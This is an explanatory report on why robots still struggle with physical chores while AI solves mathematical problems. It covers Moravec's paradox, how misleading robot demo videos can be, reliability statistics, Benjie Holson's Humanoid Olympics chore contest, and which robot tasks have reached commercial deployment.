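# Limits of current robots and generative AI at physical and creative tasks, and what they imply for near-term risk

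## Demonstrations, success rates and reliability

Generative models, which produce text, images or computer code, have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while robots that run on related models still fail at chores most people learn as children. Some people take these failures as evidence that AI able to cause severe harm is a long way off, while others conclude that it is near because particular failures have disappeared quickly. Both arguments depend on judging what a system can do and how often it succeeds, and videos and announcements are a poor basis for that judgment.

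In 2026, AI models were producing mathematical results while humanoid robots still struggled with everyday physical tasks. Within about a month that autumn, OpenAI announced a solution to a long-unsolved problem about the equations of fluid flow and then released more than 300 further mathematical results from its models (Frank, 2026, *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*). Earlier that year, a reporter for Quanta Magazine asked engineers behind two leading humanoid robots whether their machines could handle any set of stairs or any doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026). Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably," and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved. The roboticist Benjie Holson set further challenges, including making a bed, in the second part of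 *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that it knew of no one who had announced a solution to any of them by the end of the summer.

### Moravec's paradox

The usual name for this pattern is Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In its popular form, tasks that people find hard, such as chess or algebra, are easy for computers, and tasks that people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them. The standard citation is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that getting a computer to play checkers at an adult level is comparatively easy, while giving it a one-year-old's perception and mobility is difficult. A decade earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he had observed that the hardest tasks to automate were "those that humans do most naturally," and listed seeing, hearing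 and common sense reasoning. At the time he attributed this to hardware, estimating that the machines of the day ran a hundred thousand to a million times too slowly to match the human nervous system at the jobs for which it is specially wired.

The evidence for this observation dates from the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled the result as a shock, because the reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained when he wrote. Carnegie Mellon University had chess computers of grandmaster strength, but the best robots available for moving the pieces were complex and unreliable.

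Moravec explains the gap by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organized large parts of the brain for that work. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it in any absolute sense, but until computers arrived they had nothing better to compare themselves with. On this account, a task feels easy when a person has inherited good machinery for it, however much machinery the task needs.

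Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) repeats the evolutionary explanation but adds that the paradox may be due to scarce data. Language models learned from text that people put on the web, but people don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because they can't put it into words. If the obstacle is a shortage of recordings, it should shrink as companies collect them. The evolutionary explanation gives no basis for predicting when the obstacle will shrink. Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models (large models pretrained on images, text and robot recordings, then adapted to particular tasks), so it has a commercial interest in the view that more data will solve the problem.

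The most serious objection to Moravec's paradox is that nobody has ever tested it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a test that would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. The result would depend on which tasks are in the sample. Researchers have no reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and they say little about tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. If the sample contains only the remaining tasks, on which people and machines differ, the plot will slope downward whatever the full range of tasks looks like. A blog post titled *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* adds that Moravec's own claim was probably about how much computation perception and reasoning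 require, which is narrower than the rule people now attach to his name.

This objection is consistent with robot manipulation (grasping, moving and changing objects) being hard, though people sometimes confuse it with the mistaken claim that robots are bad at chores because researchers neglected them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that people have worked on manipulation for more than 65 years, and that by 1961 Heinrich Ernst had written an MIT thesis on a computer-controlled arm that picked up and stacked blocks. But manipulation's difficulty so far does not give us a law for predicting future advances. Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as a leading case of Moravec's paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The paradox seems to be a fair description of the current gap between machines' ability to prove theorems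 and their ability to make beds, but weak evidence about how long that gap will last.

### What it means to be able to do a task

Saying that a robot "can" fold a shirt may mean any of several things, which four terms help to distinguish. A demonstration is a selected example showing that a system can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers choose. A success rate is the share of attempts at a stated task that succeed under stated conditions. Reliability is a success rate high enough, and stable enough across conditions, for people to use the system without someone correcting it. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from the training data.

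Physical Intelligence's post includes both a demonstration and a success rate. The company published videos of its robots doing chores from Holson's earlier list, and reported that they succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. It also reported an average "task progress" of 72%, which gives credit for partly completed tasks and could easily be mistaken for the success rate. The company did not claim that the robots were reliable, and wrote that their behavior on these tasks was often not consistent.

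A success rate also means little without a definition of success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that 98 stated a criterion for success, no two of them the same. For grasping, one paper required the robot to hold the object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. Two papers that both report 80% success at grasping may therefore describe robots with quite different abilities. Only 70 of the 113 papers gave the number of trials behind their rates.

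How high a success rate must be to count as reliable depends on how much harm a failure does. Dropping one item in twenty is a mild nuisance if a robot handles socks, but makes it useless for handling wine glasses. The range of conditions in which a robot succeeds matters as much as its average success rate. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is a lot harder than doing one backflip on a stage. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack that closes with a zip and is then handed one with buckles. Whether current robots would cope is unclear.

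### How a video can mislead

Even an honest video can mislead viewers, because they judge a humanoid robot as they would judge a person. Hurst told Ars Technica that people who see a robot dance assume it can do whatever a person who dances could do. But dancing avoids most of the difficulty of physical work, where a robot has to predict how the world will respond to its movements. In a dance, one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently when gripped.

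Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, whether or not viewers know it, is the largest single source of confusion. In October 2024 Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI considers it pretty clear that people were controlling them remotely. When 1X launched its Neo home robot a year later, a person off to the side was steering it, according to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026). Such footage is good evidence about the robot's body but no evidence about its AI. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in charge, from which he concludes that the missing part is control.

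Teleoperation is also a routine and legitimate way to train robots. Engineers steer robots through a task many times and train a model to imitate the recordings. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* describes this method as one of the field's two main routes to better data, alongside simulation. A company may therefore have footage of the same robot doing the same chore both with and without a person in control. Labels would let viewers distinguish the two, but makers use them inconsistently. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. For three, all from the company Figure, the maker stated that the robot was autonomous, and for five the makers did not say. The sample is small, the site is little known, and the count relies on makers' statements, which may differ from how the robots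 worked. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises doubting any video whose makers do not explicitly call the robot completely autonomous.

A robot can be fully autonomous and the video still unrepresentative:

- The makers may have selected the take. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that viewers might be seeing the one success in 100 attempts. Frequent camera cuts are a bad sign, since each cut can join pieces of different attempts.

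- The makers may have sped up the footage. Robots usually move slowly, for safety among other reasons, and Ars Technica notes that companies sometimes disclose playback at two or four times normal speed. At four times normal speed, a robot that needs four minutes for a one-minute job looks as quick as a person.

- The setting may suit the robot. Many past demonstrations were so brittle that a change in lighting could make them fail. This is why roboticists at a trade show in March 2026 admired Generalist's robot, which put a phone into its box and took it out again, in a hall where the company said it had done no training for the task. Florence regards new backgrounds as basically a solved problem, at least for his own company.

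- The robot may have trained on the very objects in the picture. MIT Technology Review reported, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), that the most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before and are highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. Nothing in the footage tells a viewer which objects are new.

As early as 1991, Moravec complained that each fashionable approach to robotics "produces some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems." Still, a single unedited, autonomous success proves that that robot and its software can do the task. Five years ago, even one such success at folding a shirt seemed out of reach.

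### Three formulas

Most chores are sequences of steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step task therefore succeeds about 36% of the time when each step has a 95% chance of success, and about 82% of the time when each has a 99% chance.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
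| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The right-hand column shows why long jobs are so much harder than short ones. Understanding AI reports that current robot models are not reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks, and the table gives an idea of how much better they would need to be. A robot that improves from 90% to 99% per step goes from finishing one 20-step job in eight to finishing four in five. To someone who watched only whole jobs, this would look like a sudden breakthrough, even if the engineers had seen steady gains on each step.

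A demonstration may show a take selected from many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one good take in ten attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. One filmed success is therefore compatible with almost any success rate above zero. The same formula applies to anyone who needs something to work only once and can keep trying, which matters a good deal for misuse.

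A robot that completes n trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of n straight successes is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing n straight successes. Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the "rule of three." By the exact formula, the upper limit is 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50. Showing that failures are rarer than 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 flawless trials.

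Together, the two results show how a robot can do well in a test and still be too unreliable to be useful. A robot that completes a single step in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate of 86.1% on that step. At that rate, it would finish a chore made of twenty such steps about one time in twenty.

### When attempts are not independent

All three formulas assume that attempts are independent. In practice they often aren't, so the results can be too high or too low.

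Retries make a chain of steps more reliable than p^n suggests. If a robot notices each failure and gets one second try with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. For long chores, noticing and recovering from mistakes may matter more than a better grip. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failed attempt can break something or put the robot in a position where its first plan no longer works. A robot that drops an egg, for example, can't try again with the same egg. The second try may also be less likely to succeed than the first, because a robot that has misjudged where a handle is may misjudge it again.

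Failures that share a cause are more troublesome. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for robots, cites a robot control policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After an unrelated change to the lab, the same policy failed all 8 trials from identical starting conditions. If the success rate had still been 65%, eight straight failures would have had a probability of about 2 in 10,000, so the rate depended on the room as well as the robot.

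A shared cause of failure can make some formulas too pessimistic and others too optimistic. If everything works for a robot on 95% of days and nothing works on the rest, perhaps because of the light, each step succeeds 95% of the time. The 20-step chore also succeeds 95% of the time, because the failures all fall on the same days, so p^n is far too pessimistic. If a robot always succeeds with one mug in five and never with the others, its overall success rate is 20%, but ten tries with one randomly chosen mug have a 20% chance of producing a good take, not the 89% expected if the tries were independent.

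When the rule of three is applied to trials that depend on one another, the tester nearly always has less evidence than the number of trials suggests. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and the paper recommends either counting whole runs or correcting for the dependence. Similarly, when the claim is about transfer to unseen objects, the sample size is the number of objects tested. A hundred flawless grasps, ten on each of ten mugs, would be strong evidence about those ten mugs, but for mugs in general the sample size is closer to 10, and the robot could still fail on about a quarter of them.

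### Two inferences about danger

A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system, or people using it, cause severe harm. Two quick arguments use the cases above to predict whether such capabilities will arrive in the near term (roughly by 2030). The first is that AI cannot do some simple task, so danger is far off. The second is that AI overcame a limit within months, so danger is close. Narayanan blames thinking in the style of Moravec's paradox for both reactions, false comfort about robotics and alarmism about superhuman reasoning.

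Anyone who concludes from a robot's failure at a chore that danger is distant must assume that the chore and the dangerous act require the same abilities, or at least that the two improve together. AI's progress in mathematics by 2026 already makes that doubtful, since AI systems learned to produce proofs over the same years in which robots still failed at chores such as making beds. One must also assume that harm requires reliability. Some kinds surely do, but a 20% success rate is enough for someone who can easily try ten times and doesn't need to hide the failures.

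Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson believed home robots were 15 years away when he posted his first list of chores, and that robots were beating his test within months. The argument that fast progress means imminent danger has the better anecdotes, but it assumes that fast progress on a chore or a picture predicts fast progress on the abilities that could do severe harm. Holson's test also led to the first demonstrations of these chores, but the robots still failed on nearly half of their attempts.

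## Household chores: the Humanoid Olympics of 2025 and 2026

The chores on which Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time came from a contest that Benjie Holson announced in September 2025. Holson, who used to work at Google X and is now at OpenAI, had been disappointed by that summer's World Humanoid Robot Games, whose events included kickboxing, because he thought people mostly wanted robots to do their chores. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists 15 chores in five groups, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each group. Holson demonstrated the chores himself.

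Holson chose chores that he thought existing methods could not handle. Many company videos already showed robots folding towels and T-shirts, but he considered folding unusually easy. The robot only has to pinch, pull and let go, a camera can show whether the cloth lies flat, and an error of a centimeter or two does no harm. Other chores should be harder for robots that learn by imitating a person at the controls. These robots usually had no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, and little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing them. From videos, Holson guessed that their movements were precise to within one to three centimeters. Using a key takes more precision than that, along with some force, and using a spray bottle takes one strong finger that moves separately from the rest.

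To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the chore autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. One success was enough, so a team could win regardless of how often its robot failed.

Holson later told Scientific American that he had expected some bronze medals within a month or two, silver and gold medals over the following six months, and the most difficult chores after a year or a year and a half. In his original post, however, he estimated that one of those chores, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and at least one button to fasten, was three to ten years away.

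### Ten chores or eleven

The research group IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, when its robot went through a round-knob door in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence published its videos on December 22, about three and a half months after the contest began. Scientific American credits the company with completing 11 of the 15 chores, while Understanding AI credits it with 10. The company's post supports the lower count. It includes videos of 11 chores, but the robot peeled the orange with a metal tool, which Holson's rules forbid, and Physical Intelligence does not count that as a success. Another company, Sunday Robotics, won the medal for rolling up matched socks. By January 2026, only three chores were left.

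| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
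| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

The key task was a partial success. Holson had wanted the robot to work the right key into position after someone dropped a keyring into its hand, without putting the ring down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson left open a version in which the robot uses only the hand that receives the key. Some readers also complained that the cleaning chores rewarded robots for waving a sponge about, whether or not anything got clean.

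The 52% success rate is an average, and the text of the company's post doesn't give rates for individual chores. The average could come from ten chores that each work about half the time, or from five that nearly always work and five that nearly never do. If each attempt at a chore has a 52% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 95% chance of yielding at least one good video. The robots were also slow, taking four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the chores, according to Understanding AI. The slowest were close to Holson's limit.

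### How a robot learns a chore from recordings

Physical Intelligence trained its robots on recordings of teleoperation, a method known as learning from demonstration. It has four steps.

1. The company starts with a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from web images and text and can already connect the word "sponge" with pictures of sponges. It then trains the network on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, until the network can produce movements as well as words. The result is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out motor commands. The model in this case was π0.6.

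2. A person puppeteers the robot through the new chore, over and over. In one common arrangement the operator moves a second copy of the robot, and the first copies its motions. In another the operator wears a virtual reality headset and holds a controller in each hand. For the sock, the company recorded 176 successful examples in about eight hours, or a little under three minutes each. Most of the other chores needed less than nine hours. The team peeled so many oranges that they told Holson the corner grocery had probably noticed.

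3. The company fine-tunes the model on these recordings. For each recorded moment, the model gets the camera images and predicts how the operator moved next, and training adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to what the operator did. Nobody writes down the steps of the chore.

4. The fine-tuned model then controls the robot. In a post on π0, an earlier model in the series, Physical Intelligence explains that skilled manipulation takes up to 50 motor commands per second. The model doesn't choose these one at a time. It predicts a short run of motion, the robot carries out some or all of it, and the model takes in new images and predicts the next run. To make the motion smooth, π0 begins with random numbers and refines them into a set of movements, a technique closely related to the one behind many image generators.

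Most of the work specific to each chore went into the recordings, but the results also depended on pretraining on other robot tasks. The company gave the same fine-tuning to an ordinary vision-language model with no prior training on robot data. That model completed none of the chores and averaged 9% task progress, compared with 72% for π0.6. This is the company's own comparison, and it does not show whether the ordinary model would have caught up with many more hours of recordings.

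### Why small errors compound

A well-known weakness of imitation is that recordings of a competent operator mostly contain situations that such an operator gets into. A robot that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a chore takes T decisions, and in familiar situations the robot gets each one wrong with probability ε. In the worst case, a single mistake takes it so far from anything in the recordings that it gets every later decision wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is at most ε, and it spoils at most T − t + 1 decisions, counting itself. Adding this up over every t gives an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes:

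ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For long chores, the expected number of mistakes is about εT²/2, so it grows with the square of the chore's length, T. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic bound of this kind in 2010. If the robot could get back to a familiar situation after each mistake, the expected number would be only εT.

In a chore of 100 decisions with an error rate of one in a thousand, a robot that always recovers makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while the worst case is about 5. With 200 decisions, the robot that always recovers makes 0.2 mistakes on average, and the worst case rises to about 20.

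Real chores are rarely as bad as the worst case. A towel that lands crooked is still within reach, and operators fumble too, so the recordings include some recoveries from mistakes. Predicting a run of commands at once also helps, because the model makes fewer decisions. A one-minute chore at 50 commands per second would take 3,000 decisions if the model chose each command separately, but only 60 if each prediction covered a full second. But the robot then reacts late to anything that goes wrong mid-run.

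As a result, according to a Physical Intelligence post about learning from experience, it is relatively easy to get one of these models to succeed some of the time but quite hard to get it to succeed reliably. The remedy is training data from the robot's own mistakes. One way to get such data is to let the robot work until it starts to go wrong, have a person take over and steer it back, and add the correction to the training set. This supplies examples of the situations that a skilled operator avoids. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that repeatedly collecting an expert's answers in situations the learner has reached can reduce the growth in mistakes from T² to roughly T, provided the mistakes are recoverable.

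The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practices, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The scores are necessary because a robot that copied all its earlier attempts would also learn to repeat its errors. Physical Intelligence wrote that it could have done more to raise the success rate on Holson's chores, for example by using its work on reinforcement learning. The 52% therefore probably understates what the same robots could have achieved with more practice.

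The French startup Gobano Robotics claims that its towel-folding robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). Gobano attributes much of this to the robot's ability to detect and correct its own mistakes without help. The robot had 68% of a human worker's output, and all it did was take white towels from a heap and fold them. Holson had left this kind of chore off his list because it was too well suited to existing methods.

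### Cameras in place of touch

Holson was most clearly wrong about touch. People rely on it to find a key in a pocket or to judge how hard to press with a knife. He assumed that a robot would need to measure force before it could spread peanut butter or turn a key. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had no force sensing.

The robots had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes on something, the images show its rubber pads bending and often the object giving a little. When the robot spreads peanut butter, they show the knife bending and the bread squashing under it. The model learns how to respond from hundreds of recordings in which the operator eased off or pressed harder as the bread changed shape, so nobody programs a formula for turning these changes into forces.

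The recordings also help explain why this was possible. Holson pointed out in his original post that a robot trained this way can do no better than the person operating it, and that operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching. If an operator can make a sandwich by sight alone, the images must contain enough information for the task, and the remaining problem is to get a model to use it. Holson's argument about touch depended on how much operators could do without it, and they turned out to manage quite well.

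He was wrong about more than touch, according to what appears to be his own account of the result, reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He had thought that keys and socks would require hands with many fingers, and that washing the gripper would require a robot that its builders were willing to get wet. Physical Intelligence did all of these chores with cameras and simple pincers.

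The robot's body did limit it on two other chores. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, as Holson had predicted, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. In April 2026 the Chinese company Star Motion Era said that its robot had peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with the tool. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, Star Motion Era's robot also turned a sock inside out after training on 120 examples instead of 176. These figures seem to come from the company, and it is unclear whether Holson has accepted them. If he has, the only chores left from the original 15 are the shirt, the self-closing push door and the one-handed version of the key.

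### Broad progress or narrow skills

One reading is that a barrier an expert took seriously disappeared in a few months. Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly all of the chores about 15 months sooner than he expected. Physical Intelligence had not picked the list, so it could not tailor the chores to its robots' strengths. This was not a major research effort either. The company says most of the work was collecting recordings, and it needed no new kind of sensor or hand.

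The opposite interpretation is that the company trained narrow skills one at a time. Holson warned that the robot might not work with a different table, lighting and sock. He estimated that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

Both readings are partly right, because each finished skill was narrow but the method for acquiring skills was fairly general. The same pretrained model could learn to handle a door, a sandwich or a greasy pan from about a day of recordings for each, while the model without robot pretraining could not. The narrowness matters more to someone who wants to buy a robot, but the ease of adding a skill, which Holson underestimated, matters more for predicting which chores robots will manage next.

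The speed of the result is weaker evidence of fast progress than it seems. Physical Intelligence said that no earlier robot had demonstrated these chores, but that doesn't mean that many teams had tried and failed. Few people had a reason to record a robot turning a sock inside out until Holson offered a medal for it, so some of the chores may have been within reach for a while before September 2025. The result would be much stronger evidence of acceleration if teams had seriously attempted the chores for years without success before one succeeded within three months.

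Evidence from 2026 suggests that robots' skills may also be getting less narrow, at least for laundry. Sunday, the company whose robot had rolled the socks, reported in July that its model had a 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in settings absent from its training. It also said that the model could learn a new behavior from a single example and repeat it in other places, which is hard to reconcile with Holson's tenfold rule. The figure is the company's own, and it covers new surroundings, which may be easier to handle than new kinds of garment. But if it holds up, robots went from folding laundry in impressive videos to folding it reliably in unfamiliar rooms within a few years.

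### The harder chores of January 2026

Holson responded to the results with 15 new chores in the second part of *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. None of the earlier chores required speed, so a robot could wash a pan even if it took ten times as long as a person. Several of the new ones do, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, driving a nail flush into wood with an ordinary hammer, and winding up a yo-yo and throwing it.

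Other chores require strength and reach. To make a bed, the robot has to arrange a bottom sheet, a top sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows while moving around the mattress. Putting on a fitted sheet earns silver, and putting on a duvet cover, which Holson calls the grand-daddy of challenges, earns gold. A robot would have 46 minutes for the duvet cover, ten times as long as Holson took. Another chore is to carry a coffee table through a door with a person, and the robot has to open the door while holding its end.

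Two of the chores test whether a robot can complete many steps in a row. One is to cook an egg sunny-side up and slide it onto a plate without breaking the yolk, which Holson says he manages only two times out of three. The other is to carry the trash through a door, down a few steps and through a gate, put it in a bin, and pull the bin to the curb. Neither took Holson more than five minutes. Understanding AI notes that Physical Intelligence's latest model can track up to 15 minutes of its own earlier actions by compressing them into text, so length alone shouldn't rule these chores out. The bigger obstacle may be the number of steps that all have to go right.

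For the fingertip chores, Holson took advice from his wife, a preschool teacher, who said the children most need help opening snack packaging, so a robot can win a bronze medal by opening a granola bar. Holson describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer." Separate challenges ask a robot to find page 67 in a paperback while holding it and to sort a poker hand without showing it to an opponent. After his experience with the earlier list, Holson was less confident about guessing which of these would be difficult.

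The new chores have gone unsolved for longer. Understanding AI reported no known announced solution in early September 2026, more than seven months after Holson posted them, and there seems to have been no medal since. By the same point in the original contest, robots had done at least 12 of the 15 chores.

Bed-making is the hardest event to judge. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a demonstration from May 2026, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in under two minutes, including spreading and smoothing a comforter from opposite sides of the bed. Both robots run the same trained model and coordinate without exchanging messages, each using only its own cameras. This is impressive and much faster than Holson requires, but Figure mentions only the comforter, and Holson's rules also call for sheets and pillows. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports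 that a robot also made a bed in August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where contestants had to make up hotel rooms. It is unclear whether that bed would have met Holson's standard.

Hammering looks further off. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reported that robots at the same games broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails. This fits Holson's idea that combining speed with a strong grip on a tool is a separate difficulty, though he had made similarly plausible arguments about touch. Progress may also have slowed because Physical Intelligence has already made its point with the earlier chores, and companies that hope to sell robots may see little reason to spend weeks on yo-yos.

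### From 15 years to six

After the contest, Holson told Scientific American that he had cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to "at least six." Both figures are lower limits, so his best guess could be well over six years.

He shortened his estimate because it had included a long wait before any robot could do something useful in a human space, even as a demonstration, and that wait is over. He did not say that getting from a demonstration to a product would go any faster, and he named reliability and safety as the biggest remaining bottlenecks. He compared this to Waymo, whose cars were driving on roads in 2009, though he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

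By that comparison, six years is optimistic. It is also shorter than Rodney Brooks's experience would suggest, which is that a new technology usually takes ten years or more to go from a lab demonstration to a deployed robot. Holson's estimate could still be right if companies accept a robot that does a few chores well, or one that rolls on wheels. He favors wheels for the home because a legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone.

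## Robots at work in warehouses, factories and homes

Some robots have already moved from demonstrations to paid work, the step that Holson and Brooks were trying to time. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, surveyed them for the research group Epoch AI. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and for each one they judged whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which excludes most of the industrial robots in use today. Each task got one of five grades:

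- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings.

- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.

- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.

- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.

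- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards for safety and quality.

As of February 2026, two of the 14 tasks were in production, two were in pilots and ten were still in the laboratory. All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage. Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse was the only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks to have done so. The table below shows ten of the 14 tasks. Many of the success rates come from the companies themselves.

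| Task | Grade | Success rate | Speed | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place warehouse items | Production | Over 99%, from interviews | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in sites built for the robot |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, according to practitioners | About 7 km/h on wheels | A few small zones |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 75–95% on clothes, 99.4% on napkins | From 60% of human speed to ten or more times slower | New homes and new items |
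| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | No figure; first tries often fail | Slow | New homes and new items |
| Sort packages | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | None shown |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | 83% for threading shoelaces, often unclear otherwise | 3–5 times slower | None shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No figure | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | New homes, for some subtasks |
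| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No figure | 10 times slower | None shown |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | About 40–60% of human speed | None shown |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | No full attempt | No figure | None shown |

The grades depend a good deal on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks, so a low grade may reflect a demanding definition as much as poor performance. The cooking task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot has tried. A robot can pass the warehouse picking task without ever working in a different warehouse. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. But the survey's cable task takes place inside a cramped PC case, where no robot has attempted the full job, so it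 gets the second-lowest grade.

### Why warehouse picking came first

Amazon's Vulcan is a robot arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of candy at close to human speed. It works in a zone without people, can barely move from its spot, and calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't manage an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

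Warehouse picking suits robots in several ways. Each pick is short, so errors have little time to build up. The company controls the shelves, the containers and the lighting. A failed pick usually does little harm, because a robot that notices the failure can try again or ask for help. Even a rather unreliable arm could be useful under these conditions, but roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such deployments succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. In a warehouse with 100,000 picks a day, people would have to deal with 1,000 failures at a 99% success rate and 100 at 99.9%.

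Companies also publish figures that can be mistaken for success rates. According to The Robot Report (2026), Amazon's newer Blue Jay robot can pick, stow and consolidate 75% of the items in a warehouse. This figure describes the range of items the robot can handle, not how often it succeeds with them.

Cooking has almost none of these advantages. Kitchens differ, a meal takes many steps, and some mistakes, such as turning an egg too late, can't be undone. The most capable system in the survey, Zippy, cooks meat on a griddle for professional chefs, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Other robots had made an omelet, a peanut butter sandwich and a pan of shrimp, but none apart from specialized kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad.

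Furniture assembly has progressed even less. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley holds planks in position while a person drives all the screws. The robot handles only one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles so the robot can grip it.

### Napkins and jeans

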